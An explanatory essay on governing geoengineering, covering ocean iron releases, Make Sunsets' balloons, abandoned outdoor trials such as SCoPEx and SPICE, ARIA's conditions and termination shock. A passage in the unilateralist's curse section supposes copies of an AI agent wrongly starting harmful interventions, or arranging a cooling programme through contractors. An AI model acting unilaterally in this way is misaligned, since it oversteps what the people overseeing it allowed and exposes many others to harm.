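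No treaty deals specifically with putting particles in the stratosphere. A 1977 convention forbids hostile changes to another country's environment but does not restrict peaceful projects, and customary international law requires every state to assess significant risks. Switzerland twice tried to start a wider discussion at the UN Environment Assembly, which includes all UN members. In 2019 it led a proposal to study geoengineering and how to govern it, but withdrew the proposal after opposition led by the United States and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 it proposed a group of experts and withdrew that proposal too.

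Sur's *El negocio de tapar el sol con un dedo*, an opinion column critical of geoengineering, describes the split. The United States pressed for more research, while African countries, Mexico and others wanted any decision to begin by affirming the 2010 moratorium and to rule out field experiments everywhere. The Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, so neither proposal would have been binding, but either would have given governments a common account of the evidence to argue about.

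### Two iron releases

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean with scientists from Germany and India and some 20 tonnes of iron sulphate for an experiment called LOHAFEX. Environmental groups objected that the open ocean was not "coastal waters", and Germany's environment ministry, which had hosted the 2008 biodiversity meeting, took their side. The research ministry, which was paying for the experiment, suspended it on 13 January with the ship already at sea. It commissioned outside reviews of the environmental risks and the law, which were favourable, and let the scientists proceed on 26 January.

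The scientists spread about 10 tonnes of iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres, and roughly the same amount again about three weeks later. The compound is about one-fifth iron, so the total was about 4 tonnes of iron, at the top of the range for the 13 major trials. The algae roughly doubled within two weeks, and then small crustaceans ate much of the new growth. Diatoms, the algae whose heavy glassy shells help carbon to sink, hardly grew, because earlier natural blooms had used up the dissolved silica they need. The scientists found little extra carbon sinking. This result hurt the prospects of selling carbon credits, since much of the Southern Ocean is similarly short of silica.

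LOHAFEX shows that a government can stop an experiment and review it within two weeks, at least when it owns the ship and pays the scientists. But the review came late, when the design was finished and an expensive ship was waiting, so reviewers had little opportunity to ask for a different site or better instruments.

Three years later a private company, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, released far more iron in the north-east Pacific. The company belonged to the village of Old Massett, in the Haida Gwaii islands off Canada's west coast. Villagers had voted to lend it about C$2.5 million in the hope of reviving the salmon fishery and earning money from carbon credits. The project's director was Russ George, an American businessman whose earlier company had failed to carry out a similar plan near the Galápagos.

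In the summer of 2012, a chartered fishing boat put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into an eddy a few hundred kilometres west of the islands, five times the amount used in LOHAFEX. The company had no permit, and no independent body had assessed the plan. The public learned of it that October from *The Guardian*, which reported a bloom of up to 10,000 square kilometres.

Satellites recorded an unusually strong bloom in August. The company also took measurements, but it did not establish how much carbon sank or whether the salmon benefited. Salmon runs were large in the following two years, which supporters cite as evidence that the release worked, but runs in this region vary enormously. The 2010 sockeye run in the nearby Fraser River, two years before the release, was among the largest in a century.

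The members of the London treaties expressed grave concern, and Canadian investigators searched the company's offices in March 2013. No penalty is publicly known. The company removed George and never sold the carbon credits. The episode added to the pressure for the 2013 amendment. Canada already required permits for dumping at sea, but the company maintained that fertilising the ocean was not dumping. A stricter definition would have ruled out that argument, though preventing the fertilisation would still have required someone to stop the boat before it reached the eddy.

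### Balloons over Mexico and the United States

Make Sunsets, a two-person American company founded in 2022, sends balloons filled with sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. It sells "cooling credits", each for one gram of the gas, which is supposed to offset the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, in *No Governance Is Governance*, call this formula misleading. The sulphur lasts about a year, but the carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so a customer would have to buy about 100 credits, one a year, to offset one tonne for a century. The formula also comes from research on a worldwide programme lasting decades, and nobody independent has checked the company's releases.

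The first launches, in the Mexican state of Baja California Sur in 2022, involved two small balloons with less than 10 grams of sulphur dioxide, according to Popular Science's *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup’s unsanctioned ‘science project’*. However, Gizmodo reported that the founder, Luke Iseman, later spoke of a single balloon, and that a company blog post left open whether there had been any activity in Mexico.

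The Mexican government responded on 13 January 2023 in Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México*. It objected that the company had given no notice, had no consent from the government or nearby communities, and had not tracked or recovered the balloons. It also announced that the environment ministry would develop a strategy to prohibit such experiments. Many news outlets reported a ban, but Carabajal and colleagues describe the announcement as an intention to introduce one. According to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later had to withdraw a statement that Mexico had banned the company.

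Make Sunsets moved its launches to California and Nevada. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* counts more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulphur dioxide since February 2023. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take about 70 million times that weight every year. Iseman has pointed out that a flight from San Francisco to New York emits over 6 kg of sulphur dioxide, while the largest balloons carry less than 2 kg. The comparison is fair for air pollution but poor for cooling, because particles last far longer in the stratosphere than at the height where airliners usually fly.

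In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company, including the altitude of its releases. EPA's *Government Action*, a web page last updated in July 2025, calls the quantity released "extraordinarily low" and says the agency was reviewing whether it had the power to halt the launches, especially if they grew, or whether Congress would have to grant it. The company may run out of money before that question is settled. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had enough cash for 13 months.

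Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, is much better funded. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Stardust is developing its own reflective particle and wants governments to pay it to make, spread and monitor the material. The company says the particle is inert and harmless to the ozone layer, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. Outsiders can't check these claims until they know what the particle is. In April 2026 Stardust (2026) told its mailing list that it would disclose this and its scientific results over the following months.

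Stardust planned to fly modified jets at about 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and test the particles inside the aircraft without releasing them. The tests could have begun as early as April 2026, but SRM360 cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. SRM360 also lists earlier outdoor activities that Stardust had not made public. Stardust calls them checks of measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, and does not regard them as geoengineering experiments.

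Stardust has also written rules for itself. E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* describes a 14-page document that calls for safe materials, precise monitoring and systems that can be scaled up or down, alongside principles that the company treats as a voluntary code of conduct. Any company can publish such a code and later change it. Stardust's plan to sell only to governments is a stronger safeguard, since a government would have to answer to its own courts and to other countries. But the plan also gives the company a strong interest in persuading governments to buy.

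### State bans and the American reporting duty

Congress has passed no law specifically on solar geoengineering. Under the main national rule, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, anyone who plans to modify the weather in the United States must report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least 10 days beforehand. The regulations apply this requirement to releasing gases or particles to change how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. NOAA publishes the reports but cannot refuse an activity.

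In March 2024, David Bookbinder, the environmental lawyer who criticised the 2026 permitting law, and others asked NOAA to extend its reporting rules to Americans who act abroad, as Make Sunsets had done in Mexico, and to the sale of cooling credits. A year later he told Inside Climate News that he had not heard of any result. He thought Make Sunsets' balloons were harmless but worried about somebody releasing tonnes of material with nothing to prevent it. In 2026 Congress's auditor, the GAO, called for stronger federal oversight of weather modification, and two members of Congress then asked NOAA for a briefing, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026).

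Several states have gone further. In 2024 Tennessee became the first to prohibit releasing substances into the air for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), many more legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate the technology.

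Some supporters of these bills believe that airliners are already spraying chemicals to change the climate, which the EPA (2025) denies. In July 2025 the agency knew of only one private company, Make Sunsets, that had released material in the United States to reflect sunlight. Unlike the 2010 biodiversity decision, the bans bind everyone within the state. But they generally treat a scientist's one-kilogram test like a full programme, and they can't protect residents from particles released elsewhere, which stratospheric winds would carry into the state within weeks.

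### The unilateralist's curse

The Haida Gwaii and Make Sunsets cases are examples of unilateral action, in which one actor does something that affects many others without their agreement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued that we should expect too much unilateral action even if everyone involved means well. They called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

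Suppose that ten actors could each carry out an intervention that would in fact do harm. Each studies it separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. Anyone who reaches that judgement acts. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65%

If each actor independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two actors and nearly 100% with a hundred. The outcome depends on the most optimistic actor because any one of them can act alone.

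The three philosophers recommend that an actor in this position defer to the group's judgement, for example through discussion or a vote. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose an actor starts with even odds that the intervention is good, and everyone judges such questions correctly 90% of the time. The actor's own favourable judgement raises the odds to 9 to 1 in favour. If one other equally competent actor has studied the question and declined, the odds return to even. If nine have declined, the odds are about 43 million to 1 (9⁸ to 1) against.

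An actor often can't tell whether others didn't act because they thought the plan harmful, lacked the money, or never considered it. Only the first reason is evidence against the plan. A public register of proposals would help by recording who had turned an idea down and why.

It is also generous to assume that actors who go ahead alone have good intentions. The Haida company hoped to sell carbon credits, and Make Sunsets sells cooling credits. People with a financial interest in a plan are more likely than others to overrate it and to be in a position to carry it out.

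Giving every country a veto would produce the opposite error. If the intervention were beneficial and each of ten countries had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one would block it is again 65%. A majority vote reduces both errors. If the ten countries judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. Treaties rarely work by majority vote on matters this important, because a government that expects to lose can decline to join.

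The calculation also assumes the actors make mistakes independently, but ten copies of one AI model, given the same information, would tend to make the same mistake. The table compares ten independent actors, ten exact copies, and an intermediate case in which all ten share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| | At least one acts | All ten act | Average number acting |
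|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actors | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| Shared judgement half the time | 38% | 5% | 1 |
| Perfect copies | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Copies of an AI system are safer than independent actors if a single release does all the damage, because there are fewer separate chances of a mistake, but they are more dangerous if the damage grows with the number of releases. One extra patch of iron in the ocean may do little harm, but ten at once in the same region could do much more. Copies are also poor reviewers of each other's plans, because their agreement may amount to a single opinion.

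Real copies fall in between, since they receive different instructions and their outputs vary by chance. The curse can then return when they carry out many tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly starting something harmful on each task, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 tasks.

### Whether a small actor could cool the planet

The curse also depends on each actor being able to carry out the whole intervention alone, which is doubtful for planetary cooling. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reported a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

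Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, argue in detail for a similar conclusion. They consider a programme that would start from nothing and cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which the largest companies and richest individuals might be able to afford. Aircraft are the greater obstacle, because the programme would need between just under a hundred and several hundred specially designed planes, and none exist today. Only established aerospace companies could build them, and those companies depend so heavily on their own governments that they would be very unlikely to do so against those governments' wishes.

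That leaves ten countries with the technical ability: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. If India tried, for example, China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports. An AI agent arranging such a programme through contractors would face the same shortage of aircraft.

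Horton and colleagues support the argument with three cases from the Cold War. Research in Antarctica went ahead with the support of both superpowers, and other countries eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after both superpowers turned against it. The superpowers disagreed about Project West Ford, a US plan to put copper needles into orbit. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed giving other states what amounted to a veto over such experiments and threatened to destroy the needles by launching more in the opposite direction, but the United States launched anyway. Three cases can't establish a rule. France and China also kept testing in the atmosphere for years after the 1963 treaty, so even joint pressure from the superpowers can be slow to work.

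The conclusion is also less reassuring than it may sound, because it means the main worry is a superpower acting alone rather than a billionaire. Lazard argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. According to SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, if one country started alone, others might respond with sanctions, programmes of their own, or even military strikes.

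Horton and colleagues deliberately leave out slower, smaller and regional programmes. More countries could attempt a regional programme near the poles, where existing aircraft can fly high enough. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider private groups, such as environmental organisations, releasing particles from large numbers of small balloons. If each balloon carried 2 kg, 1°C of cooling would take about 14 million launches a day. Cooling of 0.1°C would still take 1.4 million a day, which would be hard to hide and easy to interrupt. Larger balloons would reduce the number of launches, but the groups would still need millions of tonnes of material.

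Ocean fertilisation is different because it is cheap. The Haida company needed a fishing boat, 100 tonnes of an inexpensive chemical and a loan from a village. It changed a large patch of ocean before any authority intervened, though it did not change the global climate. Many actors could afford such an intervention, so the 65% calculation is much closer to the real situation.

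## Why small climate field trials were abandoned

The Haida company released 100 tonnes of iron sulphate without a permit. University researchers planned far smaller releases to test solar geoengineering outdoors, and they usually sought some kind of approval first. Their three best-known trials still ended early, although none could have measurably changed the climate. In Britain, the SPICE team called off a balloon test in 2012. Harvard's SCoPEx project had a test flight in Sweden cancelled in 2021 and closed in 2024. That same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a salt-spray test.

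### A balloon and a hose in Norfolk

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, began in 2010 with money from Britain's public research councils. Its researchers studied which particles might reflect sunlight and how to lift them, perhaps through a long hose hanging from a balloon. They wanted to fly a small version in Norfolk to learn how such a system would move in the wind. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) describes an 18-metre balloon that would have sprayed water at a height of 1 km. The water would have evaporated or fallen as drizzle.

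The councils would pay for the flight only after a "stage gate" review by a panel of natural and social scientists and one member from a non-governmental organisation. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) lists the review's five criteria. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. The third required the team to explain the project clearly to the public, the fourth to think through how others might later use the technology, and the fifth to discuss it with the public and interested groups. Although the team planned only to spray water, it therefore had to consider the possible effects of a planetary cooling system. Some of the researchers welcomed this, while others implied that it was tedious or unnecessary.

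ETC Group, a campaign organisation, led the opposition and wrote to the government that the test would violate international guidelines. In autumn 2011 the councils postponed the flight to allow more public discussion. The following spring the project's leaders cancelled it before the panel had finished its review. They said they had learned late that people in the project had applied for a patent on part of the delivery system, which created a conflict of interest.

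ETC Group and its allies claim credit for the cancellation. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* attributes it to the patent, and Jinnah and Dove call the reasons complex and still debated. The patent is the best-supported immediate cause because the team gave that reason, though it would probably have caused less trouble in a project that was not under public scrutiny.

### An equipment test in Sweden

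Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. Frank Keutsch and David Keith led the project. A balloon would carry a gondola with propellers to about 20 km, where it would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The gondola would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved and how they changed the air's chemistry. At the cooling per kilogram estimated for a full programme, 10 kg would cool the planet by about a billionth of a degree.

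The Keutsch Group at Harvard planned a balloon flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. The group described it as a test of the gondola's steering, power and communications, with no particles or release equipment on board. It estimated that operators around the world flew more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019. The group turned to Sweden after its American balloon operator could no longer obtain launch services. In *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, the Saami Council instead says that Indigenous peoples in the United States had already stopped the project there.

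The Council represents organisations of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-west Russia. In February 2021, it and three Swedish environmental groups called for the flight's cancellation in a letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021). The flight was called off five weeks later.

Accounts differ on who stopped the test flight. SRM360 writes that the Swedish government did. In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, Kahn and Levien (2021) report that the researchers postponed it and that the Swedish Space Corporation, the launch company, suspended it under pressure from the Saami Council.

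The participants' statements are consistent. The Harvard team had promised not to fly unless the project's advisory committee recommended it. In *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), the launch company also required the committee's approval but reserved the final decision for itself. On 31 March, in a statement quoted by The Watchers (2021), the committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there. The Harvard team fully supported the recommendation, and the company announced the same day that it had decided, "in agreement with Harvard", not to fly.

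So the committee recommended the halt, the researchers accepted it, and the launch company made the formal decision. The Swedish state owns the company, which may explain SRM360's account, but none of these statements mentions a government order. The Saami Council also describes a joint decision by the company and Harvard.

The committee's consultation in Sweden never took place. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. No authority had forbidden the experiment. In Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, Keutsch says it was time to focus on other research. Jinnah and Dove also mention technical problems and difficulties with public engagement.

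### Salt spray in San Francisco Bay

In April 2024 researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda. They wanted to test their sprayer and measure the size and spread of the particles, as a step towards marine cloud brightening. They did not intend to brighten any clouds. According to Talati, the plan was to spray less than 100 tons a year. One of the 27,000 sprayers in a global programme would use that much salt in about three weeks.

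The team had permission from city staff and had checked that the trial was legal. It had no advisory committee and had not publicised the trial beforehand. The organisers kept the details quiet because they feared critics would try to stop them, according to a New York Times article that appeared after the spraying began. A day later SilverLining, a non-profit that helped fund the research, announced that the ship would also be used for public engagement. In earlier comments on Harvard's committee, SilverLining had argued that such engagement should concern decisions about investing in or using a technology, not individual studies.

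Local officials and residents learned the trial's full scope only after it had started. The city paused it, and independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Several residents and environmental groups still objected, and in June the council voted to end the trial. Since the studies had found no harm, the secrecy probably contributed to the vote.

### Harvard's advisory committee

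Harvard set up its committee in 2019, five years after the first proposal. The committee developed a framework of five reviews, covering engineering and safety, scientific merit, funding and conflicts of interest, legality, and societal engagement. The last of these took up much of the committee's time. In its final report, the committee said that engagement should begin as early as possible and without assumptions about what local people care about, involve social scientists, and include a plan for responding to what local people say.

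The committee wanted the public discussion to include the wider political implications of the research, but the researchers found this vague and restrictive. They compromised on consulting people in the area of the flight about local concerns and how research should be governed. However, the consultation was to begin only with the later flights that would release particles, according to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. The equipment test came first, so nobody had consulted the people around Kiruna about it.

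In August 2024 the committee's members published an article in Science, *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?*, about the tensions in their work. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its existence, set out the main lessons in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The committee came too late to influence the early choices, and outsiders suspected that Harvard had created it to justify a project already under way. Its members and the researchers never settled who should lead the public engagement. Bedsworth also concluded that a research team needs as much expertise in social science as in engineering to act on such a committee's advice.

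Talati, another member, adds that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment in the United States, and that some of the committee's guidance was never used. When the project moved to Sweden, almost all the members were still American citizens or residents, and none represented Sweden. The Saami Council's letter objected to this and to Harvard's having appointed the members.

In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) forwarded to a mailing list, the committee advised Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any future launch and to consult people near the launch site first. It had also found it "extremely challenging" to govern a single experiment in isolation. According to Jinnah and Dove, the committee recommended doing so only where no standard, centralised system exists.

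### Danger, emission cuts and conflicts of interest

Opponents of the trials made several separate objections, and a good answer to one may leave the others untouched.

The simplest objection is that a release might hurt people or wildlife, and the researchers might have misjudged the danger. The usual reply, that the quantities are tiny and an independent expert can check them, is convincing for all three trials. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, told Kahn and Levien that the first Swedish test carried limited risks. The people of Alameda could still reasonably have asked for the health studies before the spraying began. The objection about physical harm is far stronger against full deployment, which could damage the ozone layer or shift rainfall.

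A second objection, often called moral hazard, is that research makes cooling look like an available alternative to cutting emissions, so governments or companies will cut them less. If the cooling fails or proves unacceptable, the world will have more carbon dioxide and no substitute for the missed cuts. SAPEA, a network of European academies, takes this risk seriously in *Solar radiation modification* (2024), a review for the European Commission, but its experts disagreed about how far research would delay emission cuts.

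The best reply is that people have discussed geoengineering for decades, so one small trial adds little to the temptation to delay cutting emissions, and a disappointing result would reduce it. Disappointing results from the LOHAFEX iron trial reduced hopes of selling carbon credits. In survey experiments, hearing about solar geoengineering has mostly not reduced people's support for cutting emissions. But these surveys measure public opinion, and the worry is mainly about governments and companies that want an excuse for delay.

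The third objection concerns conflicts of interest. Researchers who stand to profit from a technology may choose flattering tests or play down bad results. The SPICE patent shows that such conflicts can arise even in a publicly funded project with a demanding review. The reply is that funders can deal with financial conflicts without abandoning the research, by requiring disclosure, restricting patents and insisting that teams publish negative results. These rules do less about reputations and careers, because someone who has worked on solar geoengineering for 20 years will have reasons to want the field to grow even without a patent. Independent review helps only if someone other than the proponent chooses the reviewers, which was not the case at Harvard.

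### The slope towards deployment

Many opponents accepted that the trials were harmless but objected to where they might lead. Their slippery-slope argument was that each trial is partly meant to make the next one possible, and adds funding, equipment and careers that depend on the work continuing. Officials would therefore find it harder to refuse deployment later, even if the evidence was bad.

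The first premise was clearly true of the Swedish flight. The team said it needed to test the gondola before any flight with particles, and the Saami Council argued in its letter that nobody could treat the test "in isolation" from that purpose. The second premise is plausible, since public programmes often acquire lobbies. The third is the most doubtful. SAPEA notes that research may also make people more reluctant to use a technology, or show that some versions of it would not work. For example, the Arctic Ice Project, which had tested hollow glass beads on ice in Alaska and Minnesota, closed in early 2025 after laboratory tests pointed to risks for the Arctic food chain.

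The worked example from the option-value argument shows how much depends on the third premise. An intervention is equally likely to bring +40 or −50, and a trial would reveal which. If officials always followed the result, the trial would be worth 20 compared with never acting. Now let s be the chance that the programme goes ahead despite a bad result. The trial is then worth

½ × 40 − ½ × s × 50 = 20 − 25s

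This stays above zero until s reaches 80%. But if the bad outcome were −500, the trial would do more harm than good once s passed 8%. The slippery-slope objection therefore requires only some chance, even a low one, that officials would ignore bad news, and a catastrophic result if they did.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would deploy the technology without a trial. If some government would deploy it without one, the average result would be −5 with the milder bad outcome and −230 with the worse one. Such uninformed deployment is the main risk of never learning, but the effect of abandoning these particular trials shouldn't be overstated. SCoPEx could have improved the assumptions about plume particles used in models, but releasing a few kilograms of chalk would have revealed nothing about the monsoon.

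The two sides also disagreed about who should consider whether solar geoengineering is ethical or governable. The Harvard team argued that no single project should have to settle this, since other fields face no such demand. The Saami Council replied that the risks are exceptional, so these issues must be settled before any experiment, in a more representative forum than Harvard's committee. Both positions imply that a project committee is the wrong place to decide. But no suitable forum exists, and governments at the UN Environment Assembly have twice failed to agree even on a study, so if researchers must wait for such a forum, they may wait indefinitely.

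### Whose consent

The Saami Council's letter contained two claims about consent, one local and one global.

The local claim was that the researchers had arranged a flight over the Saami homeland without asking the Saami. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not legally binding, states should consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* quotes opponents who said the flight violated this right to consent. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) reports that the Saami had learned of the plan from an Indigenous organisation campaigning against geoengineering.

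Keith replied that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and pointed out that the state owned the launch company. Larsson-Blind answered that a state-owned company is not the government, and neither speaks for the Saami. It is less clear whether a balloon that releases nothing "affects" the land beneath it. Even if it doesn't, asking the Saami would have taken the team little effort, and the project's committee later recommended it.

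After the Council raised concerns, the researchers offered to meet. The Council declined because it thought others would treat a meeting as a negotiation in which a few adjustments could win its agreement. As background to this refusal, *Dimming the midnight sun?* explains that Indigenous groups have often found that "consultation" means being told about a decision already made, and that they can stop a project only at the beginning, before its backers have spent much money. Objecting to even a harmless first step is therefore a practical response to economic irreversibility, and more reasonable than it may seem.

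The letter's global claim was much broader: nobody should advance research into stratospheric aerosol injection without "full, global consensus on its acceptability". It argued that everyone should agree to the research because deployment would affect everyone and research brings deployment closer. This depends partly on the slippery slope. The best reply is that requiring unanimity gives each party a veto. If each of more than 190 countries independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a useful experiment, the experiment would almost certainly never happen. A veto on research would also bind countries that suffer from climate change and might want to know whether cooling would help or hurt them.

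Supporters of the global claim can answer that this is the intended result, because they consider the technology unacceptable regardless of the research findings. Larsson-Blind raised an objection that more data would not resolve when she said that solar geoengineering conflicts with the core of the Saami worldview, in which people should adapt to nature.

Local consent has worked elsewhere. Australian researchers who sprayed sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020 first got consent from the Manduburra, the area's traditional owners, and one of their observers took part. But it can be hard to know who has the right to give it. Old Massett voted to approve the Haida iron release, but the islands' other band council had not approved it, and many Haida people rejected the project.

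### ARIA's conditions

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed a £56.8 million programme called Exploring Climate Cooling with the cancelled trials in mind. The programme funds 22 teams, most of which work on models, measurements, ethics or governance. According to ARIA's *Complaint and Environmental Information Regulations 2004 Request* (2026), five projects include outdoor experiments. One thickens Arctic sea ice with seawater. Two would spray seawater into the air to make clouds more reflective, and another would try to brighten clouds with electric charge. The fifth would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a container and recover all of it.

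ARIA sets conditions for all outdoor work. Each experiment must be no larger or longer than it needs to be for a statistically reliable answer. It may not release toxic material, and its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Before the experiment starts, ARIA publishes an independent environmental assessment and a legal one. The team must consult people near the site and obtain and publish its permits. An oversight committee, which includes Talati, reviews the plans, and ARIA releases the money for outdoor work only after its own review. Teams must also publish negative results, unless publication is likely to harm the public.

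The 24-hour rule deals well with physical danger and is much easier to check than a promise that an experiment is "small". But it also excludes some of the most informative tests. Particles stay in the stratosphere for a year or more, so a release like the one planned for SCoPEx might not qualify, which is presumably why the dust has to come back in its container.

The other conditions only partly address consent, conflicts of interest and the committee's late start at Harvard. ARIA pays for the research and chose the people who oversee it. Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, though it still has to answer requests for environmental information. ARIA's rules cover only the research it funds, and no rule for a single experiment can stop research from leading gradually to deployment.

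Of the five projects, only the sea-ice project in Canada had begun by March 2026. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 ("EIR") Request* (2026) quotes a Canadian law firm's finding that the team had all the permits it needed for the 2026 season and had "engaged with the local Inuit community". Engagement is a weaker standard than consent. As of 21 April 2026, ARIA had not approved any outdoor experiment in the UK.

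### Why some trials went ahead

The table lists the main outdoor trials, based on accounts by Low and colleagues, SRM360 and ARIA. It leaves out Make Sunsets' private releases and Stardust's activities.

| Trial | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri Izrael's experiment, Russia, 2008 | Sulphate particles near the ground | Completed |
| E-PEACE, California, 2011 | Particles released into marine air | Completed |
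| SPICE, UK, 2012 | Water at 1 km | Team called it off |
| Great Barrier Reef, since 2020 | Sea salt | Continuing in 2025 |
| CLOUDLAB, Alps, since 2021 | Particles to seed clouds | Continuing in 2025 |
| SATAN, 2021–22 | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere | Completed |
| SCoPEx, Sweden, 2021 | None in the first flight | Flight halted, project closed in 2024 |
| Alameda, California, 2024 | Sea salt | Began, then the city council ended it |
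| ARIA sea ice, Canada | Seawater on ice | Under way in 2026 |
| ARIA's other four projects | Seawater, electric charge, contained dust | Not started by March 2026 |

The Swedish flight would have released nothing and still met fierce opposition, so a small physical effect is not enough to protect a trial. SPICE and SCoPEx were both abandoned despite unusually thorough reviews, so a review does not guarantee that a trial will go ahead. But opposition to outdoor research does not stop every trial, since the Australian and Alpine ones continued.

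The cases can't show which factor decided the outcome, because the trials differed in too many ways. The Great Barrier Reef team had local consent, government backing, compliance with national law and a popular goal, protecting the reef. It also avoided the word "geoengineering". Any of these might explain why the trial went ahead, and so might chance. If every controversial trial had a 50% chance of cancellation, regardless of its review or methods, three in a row would still be cancelled one time in eight.

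The choice of cases also skews the evidence, because Low and colleagues screened 44 experiments and favoured controversial ones when choosing 21 to study in depth. They found that opposition was most visible when a network of environmental groups applied pressure, often by telling the host government that its reputation was at stake. The same groups paid much less attention to trials of crushed rock on farmland, which also aim to change the climate. This suggests that campaigns matter, but campaigners may also choose the trials that are easiest to stop.

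Some researchers have concluded that they should be less open. Bedsworth quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". E-PEACE's researchers presented their work as ordinary cloud science and met no campaign against it. The Alameda trial is evidence against being less open, but the table would not include any trial that stayed completely secret.

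## Termination shock: the harm done by stopping

Many opponents of the field trials feared that research would lead to deployment. Suddenly stopping a full programme could do serious harm, a danger that none of those trials could have caused. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, define a termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after solar geoengineering stops, and argue that fairly simple precautions would make one unlikely. Their critics mostly doubt that governments would take those precautions, or that the precautions would survive a large enough disaster.

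### Why the warming comes back

A layer of aerosol reflects sunlight but leaves the greenhouse gases in place. As long as aircraft replenish the layer, the planet stays cooler than those gases alone would make it. This difference is the masked warming. If emissions continue and the operators cancel each year's new warming, the masked warming grows while the measured temperature hardly changes.

When the flights stop, most of the aerosol is gone within two years, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the planet warms towards the temperature it would have had without the programme. Most of the warming that the aerosol had prevented over decades arrives within about ten years.

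The warming returns slowly at first, partly because the aerosol takes time to fall out of the air. Parker and Irvine estimate from observations of volcanic eruptions that 98% of it remains after a week and 92% after a month, and that the amount takes more than eight months to halve. The oceans also delay the warming because they take years to heat up.

### Stopping with 1 °C masked

A simple energy-balance model shows how the two delays combine. It treats the Earth's surface as a single body that gains and loses heat:

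C × dT/dt = F × (1 − e^(−t/a)) − k × T

T is the warming since the flights stopped, and t is the time in years. F is the heating the aerosol was cancelling, in watts per square metre, and a is the aerosol's lifetime. The bracket is the share of that heating that has reappeared. C is the heat needed to warm the surface by one degree. The last term is the extra heat the surface loses to space and to the deep ocean as it warms, and k is that loss per degree of warming.

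The warming that eventually returns is M = F/k, and the surface's response time is τ = C/k. Starting from T = 0, the solution is

T = M × [1 − (τ × e^(−t/τ) − a × e^(−t/a)) ÷ (τ − a)]

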